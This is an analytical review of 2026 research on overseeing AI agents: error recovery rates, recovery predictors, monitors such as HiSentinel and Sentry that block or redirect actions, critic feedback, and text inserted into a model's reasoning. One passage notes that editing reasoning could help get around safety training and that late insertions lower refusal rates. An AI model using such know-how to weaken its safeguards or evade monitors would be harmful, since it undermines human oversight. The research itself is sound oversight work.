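| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 49 |

Kimi K2.5 corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors and left slightly fewer uncorrected. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8% of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 52.7%. The gap between the two Claude models is therefore not due to the older one making its errors on harder tasks.

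The agents also often succeeded on different tasks. Of the shared tasks on which at least one agent corrected all its errors, all three did so on only 7.8%, and just one did on 52.9%. Some of this variation is probably luck, since the dataset has only about one run per agent per task.

The web figure is hard to compare with the others because the model, the tasks and the evidence all differ. The web traces contain no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries, since they could confirm one only from the recorded feedback and page data.

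When agents recovered, they usually did so quickly. The median delay from onset to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest delays were 78 and 48 steps. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after onset, and most of the variation was in how long they took to correct it. Of the desktop errors that agents visibly recognised and corrected, 73.3% were fixed within two steps of recognition.

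These medians leave out the errors that agents never corrected, and an overseer of a live run can't tell in advance which errors those will be. Of 100 desktop errors, the agent will correct about 55, at least 27 of them within two steps. That leaves at most 73 uncorrected after two steps, and about 45 of those will persist. So the chance that a desktop error persists rises from 45% when it occurs to at least 62% if it is still uncorrected two steps later. On web tasks, the chance rises from 67% to at least 80% after three steps. An overseer can therefore learn a good deal from a short wait, provided that the error doesn't do its damage in the meantime.

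### Errors that stay hidden

Newer agents did much worse in *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on their own failures. The researchers collected 619 failed runs by six agents, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3. In each run they located the root cause, which they defined as the earliest mistake that the agent made while the task was still solvable and never undid. Each agent then resumed its own failed runs from points up to 25 steps after that mistake, without being told that anything was wrong.

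GPT 5.5 did best, completing 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. No agent explicitly noticed the inherited error more than 44.0% of the time at any resumption point. Noticing it didn't help much. Averaged across the agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error, compared with 12.2% when it didn't.

This is compatible with ReInBench, which includes successful runs and errors that agents went on to correct. Hu and colleagues' definition of a root cause excludes such errors. The errors they kept also took far longer to show, with a median of 17 steps, and 60% of those that became explicit at all did so only at the final step. An agent that types into the wrong box sees the result on the next screen, but one that takes its figures from the wrong year may see nothing odd for the rest of the run. Waiting works well for the first kind of error but does little for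 the second, and some errors become irreversible before they are visible.

Other studies count recovery differently, so their rates differ. *ReInBench* counts a correction made at any later point in the trace. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests models on tasks in a video game, allows ten decisions after the first error and found recovery in 179 of 565 cases (31.7%). *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a recovery only if the agent then solves the whole task.

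In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They pushed agents off course and checked whether the agents restored the earlier state precisely enough that replaying the rest of the original run still completed the task. An agent that reached the goal by another route would fail this test but could pass ReInBench's. EvoCUA-32B, a strong open-weight agent, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time without help. Giving agents the earlier state as an explicit target raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average across those tested. So an agent that doesn't go back on its own may still be able to when told to.

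### What happened after a correction

Duan and colleagues also examined whether correcting one error helps an agent correct later ones. They paired each corrected error with every later error in the same trace, which gave 613 pairs. Agents corrected the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. When the agent corrected both errors, the second correction took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs.

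The researchers suggest that an agent can reuse what it learned from the first correction. That may be right, but every pair starts with a corrected error, so we can't compare these later errors with ones that followed an uncorrected error. The same pattern would appear if some types of error were easier to fix.

Suppose half of all errors are of an easy type that agents correct 90% of the time, half are of a hard type that they correct 10% of the time, and agents learn nothing from either. Nine in ten corrected errors will then be easy. After correcting one error, agents will correct a later error of the same type 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and one of the other type only 18% of the time. These numbers are invented and exaggerate the difference, but the difference arises without any learning.

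The counting rules may widen the gap further. If an agent corrects a mistake and then repeats it, ReInBench records a new error, so an agent that makes and fixes the same mistake five times contributes ten same-type pairs. A few such runs could account for many of the 200 same-type pairs. The speed comparison also counts ties in favour of the later correction. With delays this short, ties must be common, and if a third of the pairs were tied, chance alone would give 67%.

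Agents completed the task more often when they corrected all their errors. Among the 727 traces with at least one error, the completion rate was 60.0% when agents corrected every error, 18.0% when they corrected some and 20.6% when they corrected none.

An easy task or a capable agent makes both corrections and success more likely, so we can't conclude that correcting errors tripled the success rate. The groups also differ in the number of errors per trace, because a trace needs at least two to fall into the middle group. That probably helps to explain why correcting some errors looks no better than correcting none. Recovery also means that the error no longer obstructs the task, so a run that reached its goal will tend to have recovered from its errors almost by definition.

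In the 40% of tasks that failed even though the agent corrected every annotated error, some agents may have run out of steps. In other cases, the annotators may have missed the error that caused the failure, and an error that annotators miss is probably hard for the agent to notice too. If so, agents correct less than 54.8% of all their desktop errors.

Testing whether a correction causes success requires continuing from the same point with and without it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* for a correction that came from outside the agent. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, did household chores in the ALFWorld simulation. At one point the researchers replaced its current observation with one from two actions earlier. They then continued the run twice, once without a correction and once with an extra "look" action that returned the current state.

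Across 106 tasks, an immediate look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the original observation had been correct, it turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. In a further test on 67 tasks, a look delayed by four actions turned 10 failures into successes. Eight of those 10 runs also succeeded when the researchers hid what the look returned, so most of the improvements didn't depend on the new information. INT-BENCH lacked a control in which the run was cut with no message, which might have shown something similar. Self-recovery would be harder to test this way, because the experimenter would have to stop an agent from correcting itself.

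### Predicting recovery with ReCoF

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will correct it. An overseer could wait if ReCoF predicts recovery and otherwise consider intervening. A person or another program first has to identify the step with the error, because ReCoF doesn't detect errors. ReCoF then receives the task goal and up to five steps of the trace ending with the error, including any recorded reasoning, actions, feedback and screenshots.

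Its first component, the Recovery Pattern Experts, is a set of classifiers trained on past errors whose outcomes are known. Each classifier scores how likely an error is to persist. It uses the text and screenshots, which existing models convert into lists of numbers, and information about recent changes, such as whether the agent is repeating an action.

The second component, Conditional Decision Fusion, brings in a language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which reads the same steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the error will persist. A logistic regression combines this verdict with the classifiers' scores and the identity of the agent. The verdict also changes how much each score counts. With z = 1 if the language model predicts that the error will persist and z = 0 if it predicts recovery, the weight on a classifier's score is

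weight = u + (2z − 1)v

where u and v are learned from past outcomes. If u were 1 and v were 0.4, the score would have a weight of 1.4 when the language model expects the error to persist and 0.6 when it expects a recovery.

The researchers tested ReCoF on 238 desktop errors from tasks it had not seen. They treated a persistent error as the thing to detect. Precision is then the share of errors flagged as persistent that really do persist, and recall is the share of persistent errors that ReCoF flags. F1 combines the two:

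F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting persistent errors and one for detecting errors that the agent corrects. A predictor that does well only on the more common outcome therefore gets a low score. Judging by the test rates, Kimi K2.5 corrected 37 of its 55 errors. A predictor that always predicted that the agent would correct its error would be right 67% of the time but have a Macro-F1 of only 40%.

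The table compares ReCoF with GLM-5.3-Flash alone, which the researchers simply asked for a prediction.

| Agent | Macro-F1, ReCoF | Macro-F1, language model alone | Recall, ReCoF | Recall, language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 68.8% | 74.7% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 72.9% | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 44.4% |

ReCoF did better for all three agents, though some of the differences are based on very few errors. Only 23 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's test errors and 18 of Kimi K2.5's persisted, so ReCoF's higher recall means it found two or three more errors for each agent. The evidence is firmer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where ReCoF found about 40 of 53 persistent errors and the language model alone found 30.

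Converting the published rates into rough counts shows what an overseer who followed ReCoF would do.

| | Error persisted (94) | Agent corrected it (144) |
|---|---|---|
| ReCoF predicts persistence: intervene | 65 | 30 |
| ReCoF predicts recovery: wait | 29 | 114 |

This overseer would send 95 messages instead of 238, and about 30 of them would concern errors that the agent was going to correct anyway. But it would also send no message about 29 errors that the agent never corrected. Whether this is an improvement depends on the resources each message takes and how often messages do harm. The researchers chose ReCoF's cut-off to give a high Macro-F1, so it doesn't take either into account. If messages rarely do harm, the break-even rule gives a lower cut-off, and the overseer would send more messages.

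### What a message would have added

Nobody intervened in any of these runs, so ReInBench estimates how often agents correct their own errors but not how much an intervention would help. No message may have been able to fix an error that persisted, and a message might have saved ten steps on an error that the agent eventually corrected.

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of help directly, with different agents. Sentry is a program that detects problems such as loops, stalled progress and claims that the observations don't support, and gives the agent advice based on earlier recoveries. The researchers continued runs from 200 points at which Sentry was about to give advice, once with the advice and once without. The agent recovered within ten steps in 121 of the runs with advice and 67 of those without. The run with advice ended with a better score in 74 pairs,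 a worse one in 25 and the same score in 101.

Sentry itself judged whether the agent had recovered, but people who checked a sample agreed with its judgement in about 82% of cases. In 66 pairs the agent recovered only with advice, and in 12 it recovered only without it. By the break-even rule, advice at such moments does more good than harm once the chance that the error persists exceeds about 27%. In ReInBench, that chance was 45% for desktop errors. If the figures carried over, an overseer that had to decide at the onset of an error whether to speak would do better to speak, even though agents correct most of these errors themselves. It is very uncertain whether they do carry over, because the tasks and agents differ. Each continuation was also run only once, so some of the differences in recovery are due to luck.

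The advice helped only because Sentry was selective. In one variant, it gave guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not it had found a problem. The agent then averaged 0.136 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 0.170 with no help and 0.468 with the full system.

Paired runs also help interpret reports from systems already in use. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that sends corrective guidance to coding agents. In an evaluation on more than 10,000 real runs, it resolved 90% of the misbehaviours that required a single intervention. That percentage doesn't show how many the agents would have resolved alone. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, 55 of the 121 agents that recovered with advice also recovered without it.

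## A small model that redirects or pauses a coding agent: HiSentinel

Sentry, the program Ji and colleagues tested, advises an agent after something has gone wrong. HiSentinel, a small language model that oversees coding agents, acts slightly earlier. It reads each action the agent proposes and can block it before it runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, justify this early check with figures from 1,184 failed runs. Half the agents had made the decisive error by step 7, and half were beyond recovery by around step 12. The first visible sign of failure typically came only around step 16.

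### How early the decisive error comes

These figures come from *Failure as a Process* (2026), by a different Zhao, Li and colleagues. The researchers collected runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted annotations for each failed run, and two people checked them against the whole trace. The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, determined the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never corrected that error.

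In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and GPT-5 assumed it had worked. By step 6, it had settled on the wrong folder. No error message appeared until step 23, when it tried to save its work.

Within a single failed run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in is only one step, even though the overall medians for the two events are about five steps apart. There was no gap in 39% of the failed runs, and a gap of three steps or more in 44%. An overseer that reads the trace every five steps would therefore often see the error only after lock-in. Lock-in only describes what the agent did alone, though, so a good message might still have rescued some runs after it. An early error isn't enough reason to intervene, since 71% of the successful runs also contained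 an error that the agent corrected.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read prefixes of 600 runs, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in. The HiSentinel paper cites this as evidence that early detection is hard, but the monitor was asked whether the run had already passed lock-in, so any flag before that point was wrong and a perfect monitor would have flagged none. A more useful result is that it recognised at most 29% of the cases that had passed lock-in. When it was given only the task's name instead of its core requirements, it recognised 18%.

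Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, have firmer evidence because they restarted agents from the middle of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. They restarted each run about 330 times in total to estimate the agent's chance of success at different steps. Across 47 failed runs of one agent, the largest drop in that chance came a median of 28% of the way through the run. A median of six steps after the drop, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the chance of success was below 15%.

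This supports intervening early, but not necessarily blocking actions. In 81% of the runs, the largest drop came at a step where the agent was only reading something. The harm in those steps comes from the conclusion the agent draws from what it reads, and an overseer could correct that just as well one step later. Checking before execution has a clearer advantage when the action changes files or is hard to undo. In 30 of the 47 runs, the loss was spread over several steps, so no single moment was decisive.

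### Allow, redirect or pause

At each step, HiSentinel receives the task, the prefix and the exact action that the agent has proposed. It then chooses one of three responses:

- **Allow.** The action runs unchanged, and the agent receives no message.
- **Redirect.** The action doesn't run. The agent receives a short message about the problem and proposes a new action.
- **Hard pause.** The run stops until a person supplies missing information, a preference or permission.

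In one task, an agent had to stop the documentation tool Sphinx from warning about missing pages that an extension would generate later, while keeping the warnings for pages that really were missing. It proposed a condition that did nothing, so the program would still have reached the code that issues the warning. HiSentinel blocked the edit and asked for a more focused correction. The agent reread the code and moved the check earlier, which solved the task that the same agent had failed without HiSentinel.

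HiSentinel comes in two sizes, 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, both far smaller than the agents it oversees. It can read about 16,000 tokens at once. In 906 of one set of 1,869 checks, the prefix was too long, so the program cut off the oldest text. HiSentinel may therefore judge a late action without seeing the early step where the agent adopted a wrong idea.

### Training with hindsight

The result of an action is good evidence of whether the action was a mistake, but an overseer that acts before execution can't see it. Zhao and colleagues therefore used results only during training. Their dataset, SWE-Intervene, contains 6,923 decision points from recorded software-engineering traces. GPT-5.5 read each decision point and what happened next, then labelled it allow, redirect or hard pause. Its instructions were to choose redirect or hard pause only if intervening would improve the chance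 of completing the task. An imperfect action was not enough to justify intervening, especially if the agent was already correcting it.

People then checked the 2,252 points that GPT-5.5 had provisionally marked for intervention and rejected 570 of them. The check concentrated on needless interventions, so it probably did less to find places where GPT-5.5 had wrongly allowed an action.

Natural pauses are rare in recorded runs. To get more examples, the researchers used conversations in which a coding agent had asked its user a question. They removed the question and the reply, and trained HiSentinel to recognise from the earlier text alone that the agent needed to ask.

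A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, served as the teacher. It saw the recorded continuation and the outcome, and estimated the probability that an overseer should intervene. The small model, or student, saw only what it would see in a live run. It learned partly from the labels and partly from the teacher's probabilities, which also convey how clear a case is. The teacher only separates allowing from intervening, so training adds together two of the student's probabilities before comparing the models:

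P(intervene) = P(redirect) + P(hard pause)

loss = label loss + λ × m × τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. λ sets the teacher's weight (at most 0.25 here), and τ softens both models' probabilities before the comparison. The filter m is 1 if the teacher's hindsight was useful and 0 otherwise.

To set m, the researchers got two estimates from the teacher, one with the outcome visible and one with it hidden. The estimate made with the outcome visible passes the filter if it favours the labelled answer and gives that answer a higher probability than the other estimate does. Suppose the labelled answer is to intervene, and the teacher's probability of intervening rises from 0.6 with the outcome hidden to 0.9 with it visible. The student then learns from the 0.9. If the probability instead falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the student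 learns from the label alone.

GPT-5.5 made the labels after seeing what happened next, and the filter checks whether the teacher, also judging in hindsight, agrees with them. The filter's weakness is that an example passes if both blame an action merely because the run later failed.

The researchers trained HiSentinel's messages separately from its decisions. The model first learned from 1,345 examples of feedback, then from 800 pairs of messages, one better than the other. They froze the part of the model that chooses between allowing, redirecting and pausing, so this training couldn't change when it intervenes. In tests of the finished system, 77% of messages were based on evidence in the trace and 74% gave the agent something it could act on. When the researchers trained decisions and messages together, the rates were 67% and 63%.

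### What one recorded continuation can support

For each decision point, the annotator saw only the continuation that actually happened. If the agent's action ran and the task failed, the trace doesn't show whether a message would have prevented the failure. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are judgements informed by hindsight and do not measure the difference between intervening and waiting.

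Such judgements can be far from measured results. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then restarted the agent just before and just after the marked step. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps. For GPT-5.5, one of the four models, it did not fall at 21 of 36. GPT-5.5 also marked a mistake in 4 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did little better, as the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-marked steps that the researchers tested.

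They also calculated what would happen if a program restarted the agent at these steps. Restarting at steps chosen using the measured chances would raise expected success from 44% to 57%. Restarting where the language models flagged a mistake would lower it by three to eight percentage points, partly because the models would also interrupt successful runs.

HiSentinel's labels may be better than these, because GPT-5.5 answered a more relevant question and people discarded a quarter of the interventions it proposed. But measuring the effect of a message directly would take a lot of compute. Running 16 continuations with a message and 16 without at every decision point in SWE-Intervene would require more than 220,000 runs.

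### Results on 50 tasks

The main test used 50 tasks chosen to resemble the full SWE-bench Verified set. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 15 of them alone and 22 with the larger HiSentinel. With HiSentinel, it solved eight tasks it had failed alone (rescues) and failed one it had solved alone (a regression).

An exact sign test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if HiSentinel were as likely to spoil a run as to rescue one. The test uses only the nine tasks whose outcome changed and treats each as a coin toss. Of the 512 possible sequences of nine tosses, 10 contain at least eight heads and another 10 contain at least eight tails, so p is 20/512, or about 0.04.

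That is modest evidence of a benefit for this agent on these tasks. It depends heavily on individual outcomes, since seven rescues and two regressions would have given a p of 0.18. The size of the benefit is even less certain. The gain was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 25 points by the usual approximation for paired results. It was also the largest of several gains, so it is more likely to be an overestimate.

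The table shows how many tasks each agent solved. The second set, Ask or Assume, has 100 tasks from which its designers removed important details.

| Agent | 50 tasks: alone | With 0.6B | With 1.7B | Ask or Assume: alone | With 0.6B | With 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15 | 18 | 22 | 23 | 28 | 33 |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 24 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | not tested | 33 | 58 | not tested | 61 |

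All ten comparisons favour HiSentinel, so the main result is less likely to be pure luck, but they share tasks and baselines and are therefore not independent. On Ask or Assume, another language model held the full task description and played the user, so no person took part in the pauses. The other oversight systems in the study could also ask this simulated user for help but rarely did. Part of HiSentinel's advantage there may come from asking for the missing details, which is useful but different from recognising a bad action.

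The number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18 when Zhao and colleagues reran the system with some intermediate calculations stored for reuse to save computation. In principle this shouldn't affect the answers, but tiny numerical differences changed 13 of 896 otherwise identical decisions. The researchers attribute the fall to these differences. However, only three of the 13 changed an intervention that took effect, so ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the fall. A gain of three tasks would not be statistically significant even if it came from three rescues and no regressions (p = 0.25).

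This also makes it harder to tell how much hindsight contributed. The table compares versions of the larger HiSentinel. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for the three responses.

| Training | Macro-F1 | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no teacher | 76.4 | 17 |
| Teacher without hindsight | 77.2 | 18 |
| Teacher with hindsight, no filter | 78.7 | not tested |
| Full method | 81.8 | 22 |

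Hindsight brought the model's decisions closer to labels that were also made with hindsight. The evidence that it helped solve tasks is weaker, because the full method's lead of four tasks over a teacher without hindsight is no larger than the drop in the rerun. The closer match to the labels came mainly from pauses. On redirects alone, the teacher without hindsight produced a slightly better student, with an F1 of 68.2 compared with 66.3.

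HiSentinel did much worse on traces from another source. On RootSE, a set of failed coding runs not used in training, the larger version named the exact decisive step in 9.8% of cases. That was still better than the other methods tested on the same small models, which reached at most 3.9%.

### How Zhao and colleagues judged the interventions

HiSentinel intervened 242 times in the 50 tasks. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of these interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. They based each judgement on the task, the proposed action and the trace before the intervention. They ignored what happened afterwards because bad advice sometimes precedes a lucky success.

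This is a fair way to assess a decision made under uncertainty, but it doesn't measure benefit. The 109 interventions judged beneficial led to at most eight rescues, so most either failed to solve the problem they addressed or addressed one that didn't determine whether the task succeeded. They may still have saved the agent some work. The paper doesn't report who made the judgements, how often judges agreed or whether they knew which system had intervened. If the judges used the same criteria as the training labels, the count would also favour the only system trained on those labels.

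The researchers compared HiSentinel with two systems that rely on a prompt alone. SWE-PRM reads the recent part of the trace every five steps, checks it for 12 kinds of error and gives the agent written advice. Step-by-Step inspects every proposed action, as HiSentinel does. All three used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to oversee Qwen3-Coder-30B.

| | HiSentinel | SWE-PRM | Step-by-Step |
|---|---|---|---|
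| Interventions | 242 | 284 | 24 |
| Judged beneficial | 109 | 3 | 1 |
| Rescues | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Regressions | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Solved (15 without help) | 22 | 10 | 16 |

SWE-PRM intervened slightly more often than HiSentinel and did far worse, so HiSentinel's gain can't come simply from sending many messages. This fits the finding by Vasudev and colleagues that interrupting an agent can cause more failures than it prevents. But SWE-PRM failed only six tasks that the agent solved alone and solved one that the agent failed (p = 0.125), which isn't enough to show that it does harm in general. With an even smaller overseer, SWE-PRM solved 16 tasks, one more than the agent alone.

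SWE-PRM's results probably depend more on which model does the reviewing than on when it reviews. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave SWE-PRM's original prompt to Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, and added a reminder for agents that were running out of steps. The agent Qwen3-32B then solved 40.6% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 8.8% alone. The low count of three beneficial interventions out of 284 is therefore due more to the use of an untrained small model than to periodic review.

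Other systems act in response to what the agent does rather than at fixed intervals. According to *PAUSE* (2026), LivePlan asks for advice when simple rules detect problems such as repetition or lack of progress. PAUSE intervenes once, at the agent's first edit to the source code, whether or not anything looks wrong. This avoids repeated reviews, but in 35 of the 47 failed runs that Shen and colleagues measured, the largest drop came at or before the first edit. A message at that point would often have to correct a mistaken diagnosis the agent had already adopted.

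### Guidance every five steps

Gandhi and colleagues trained small critic models, with four or eight billion parameters, to give agents general guidance without writing the code for them. The critics send feedback every five or ten steps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the training examples. The researchers then trained the smaller critic further on pairs of good and bad guidance.

On the full 500 tasks, the best of the trained critics for each of six agents raised that agent's success rate by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. All six gains have p-values below 0.001, which is much stronger evidence than 50 tasks can provide.

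Some of the improvement may have come from reminding agents to submit their work. Agents had 150 steps, and after step 100 the prompt told the critic to recommend submitting any useful work. Without a critic, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted in only 36% of runs and solved 21.6% of tasks. An untrained critic raised these figures to 70% and 29.8%, and the best trained critic raised the share of tasks solved to 37.6%. Gandhi and colleagues did not test the reminder alone, but it can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-OSS-120B already submitted in 95% of runs without a critic. An untrained critic lowered that agent's success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while a trained one raised it to 34.8%.

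Zhao and colleagues also tried the public four-billion-parameter critic on their 50 tasks. With its help, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 14 tasks instead of 15, and Devstral solved 12 instead of 10. Fifty tasks are too few to show whether these results contradict the larger study, which used different agents and allowed 150 steps instead of 100.

### Guidance compared with solutions

Gandhi and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback to find out whether an overseer should give detailed instructions. In high-level feedback, the overseer could tell the agent that it was repeating itself or pursuing the wrong goal. In detailed feedback, the overseer could also include commands and code. The figures are the percentages of the 500 tasks that the agent solved.

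| Critic | Agent | No critic | High-level | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 26.8 | 40.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 38.2 | 48.0 |
| Trained 8B critic | Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Trained 8B critic | Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 25.2 | 24.6 |

Detailed feedback from Opus 4.6 worked much better, largely because the agents copied it. In 23 of 50 tasks with detailed feedback every five steps, more than 30% of the lines in the submitted code came directly from Opus's messages. With high-level feedback, this happened in one task. Solution leakage was an unwanted side effect of the teaching messages in INT-BENCH, but here it raised the success rate as long as the overseer's solution was right.

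When it wasn't, copying did harm. In one task, Opus suggested changing existing code or possibly adding a new class. The agent chose the new class, which the correct fix didn't need, wrote 46 lines around it and failed.

High-level training examples gave the small critic slightly better results, but the differences were only six and three tasks out of 500, too few to show that guidance works better than solutions. A more cautious reading is that a small overseer gains nothing from learning to give the agent code, because its code is less likely to be right. Opus's advice was also expensive. With detailed feedback, each task cost about $0.34 for Qwen3-32B and its critic together, compared with $0.05 for the agent alone.

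The trained critics didn't always keep to general guidance either. The prompt used to produce their training examples ruled out suggestions about where in the code to look, but in one successful run the critic named a file and a line number. In another run, the critic spoke 13 times and kept sending the agent back to the same part of the code, and the agent stopped acting on its advice.

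## Messages inserted into a model's reasoning

HiSentinel can block an agent's action and send the agent a message, but only after the agent has finished reasoning about that step. An overseer can also insert text while the model is still reasoning. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so a program can pause the model, add a sentence and let the model continue much as if it had written the sentence itself.

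A user's message is different because markers in the text identify it as the user's, and it normally comes before any of the reasoning. Let M be the model, x the prompt, r the reasoning so far and v the added text. The next token then comes from

M(x + v, r) if v is part of the prompt

M(x, r + v) if v is inserted into the reasoning

In the second case, the overseer can read r before choosing v. Only whoever runs the model can do this. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) notes that most providers of closed models don't let customers edit the reasoning, and that allowing it could help people get around a model's safety training.

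### Insertion at the start, middle and end

Thinking Intervention, the method in that paper, adds a prepared sentence to the model's reasoning when a trigger appears, such as the marker that opens the reasoning or the word "wait". If a user asks for an itinerary without commas, the program can start the reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The researchers tested this on six open reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including QwQ-32B and several models distilled from DeepSeek R1. The tasks were to follow explicit instructions, ignore irrelevant instructions hidden in data, and refuse harmful requests.

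Insertion helped on all three tasks. With an inserted message, R1-Qwen-32B ignored 50% of the hidden instructions, compared with 35% without one. But putting a similar reminder in the prompt raised the figure to 46%, so most of the gain didn't require inserting text into the reasoning. Insertion beat the prompt reminder for four of the six models, tied for one and did worse for one. Using both worked best for every model.

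The researchers also moved the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" to different points in the reasoning. When the prompt included a safety reminder too, the model refused about 70% of harmful requests with the sentence at the start and about 50% with it in the middle or at the end. It answered about 96% of harmless requests with the sentence at the start and nearly 98% with it later. On a second set of harmful requests, inserting the sentence later lowered the refusal rate by 10 to 20 percentage points.

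The paper's explanation is that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a long time in the wrong direction, but the researchers did not test this. They examined attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of the earlier text, but only to compare insertion with prompting. A simpler explanation is that a sentence inserted late has less reasoning left to influence. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying how much the model has already written while keeping the amount still to come the same.

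This result also gives limited guidance on when an overseer should intervene, because the inserted sentence was the same whatever the model had written. A general reminder can come at the start without losing anything, but an overseer can't correct a mistake until the model has made it. In INT-BENCH, Oracle messages repaired a smaller share of failures than the earlier Standard messages. This fits the same pattern but has the same two explanations.

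The inserted text doesn't seem to need to sound like the model's own thought, since changing "I am" to "You are" made little difference. A longer, stricter sentence raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by about 10 points, but it also lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered by more than 10 points.

An early insertion can also contain too little to help. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) placed part of an earlier run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results, in an agent's history before the agent began a scientific task. When the task was to carry out a known procedure, such as building a machine-learning model to predict a property, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve performance. When the agent had to work out a molecule's structure or identify unknown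 ions, it improved only if it received all but the last step or two. Little reasoning remains at that point, so the improvement mostly shows that the agent can finish a nearly complete run.

### A reminder before a takeover

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combined a reminder with a forced stop. A fast model called Jev, sold by TypeSafe AI, reads along while a slower model reasons. Jev takes a text and a statement about it and returns the probability that the statement is true, but it doesn't write messages.

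Roughly every 256 tokens, the program pauses the reasoning at the end of a line and asks Jev about one specific behaviour. For overthinking, the statement is that the model has reached a final answer and keeps checking it without naming any particular concern. For unanswerable questions, it is that the model has noticed missing or contradictory information but is still trying to give a definite answer. If p is Jev's probability, the program updates a score S:

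S ← max{0, S + ln(p/(1 − p))}

The score S rises when the probability is above 0.5 and falls when it is below. The first time S rises above zero, the program inserts a reminder and resets S. The reminder for overthinking begins "You may be repeating verification that adds nothing new" and includes a request to judge whether the recent checks are useful. If S then falls back to zero, the episode ends. If S instead reaches a threshold h, the program's response to overthinking is to close the reasoning and give the model 64 tokens to write its answer. For an unanswerable question, the program writes "I don't know" and leaves the model to explain why.

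One question asked for the length of the longest piece of a 20-metre pole that had been cut into many pieces in a way that left it 30% shorter. Working alone, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote 32,768 tokens without settling on an answer. With SOMA, Jev's second estimate of 0.75 raised S to 1.10 and triggered a reminder. In response, the model decided that "many" meant two. The next two estimates, 0.87 and 0.90, raised S from zero to 4.10, past the threshold of 3, and the program took over after 1,189 tokens.

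The table gives the averages. All the questions in the first two rows have answers, but half of those in the last three rows do not.

| | Qwen3-8B alone | With SOMA | R1-Distill-Llama-8B alone | With SOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, overthinking test | 91.0% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Change in tokens | – | −36% | – | −16% |
| Abstained, unanswerable | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| Abstained, answerable | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
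| Correct, answerable | 88.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 80.7% |

SOMA cut the reasoning models' token use by 36% and 16% without lowering average accuracy. The small rises in accuracy mean little, since each model attempted each question once and 0.3 points is about six of the 2,117 questions. The token counts exclude Jev's work, which the user pays for at every pause.

Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17 and 21 points. Every takeover counts as an abstention whatever the model would have written, so this increase is more a measure of Jev than of the reasoning models. False abstentions also rose. If a correct answer and a correct abstention are worth the same, the gains for Qwen3-8B outweigh the losses only when at least 19% of questions are unanswerable. For the other model the figure is about 7%. In many ordinary uses of a model, the share of unanswerable questions may be below one or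 both of these thresholds.

Qian and colleagues tested only two reasoning models, both with about eight billion parameters, and one proprietary monitor, Jev. It's unclear whether a larger model would respond to the reminders the same way, or whether another monitor could replace Jev.

### What the reminder added

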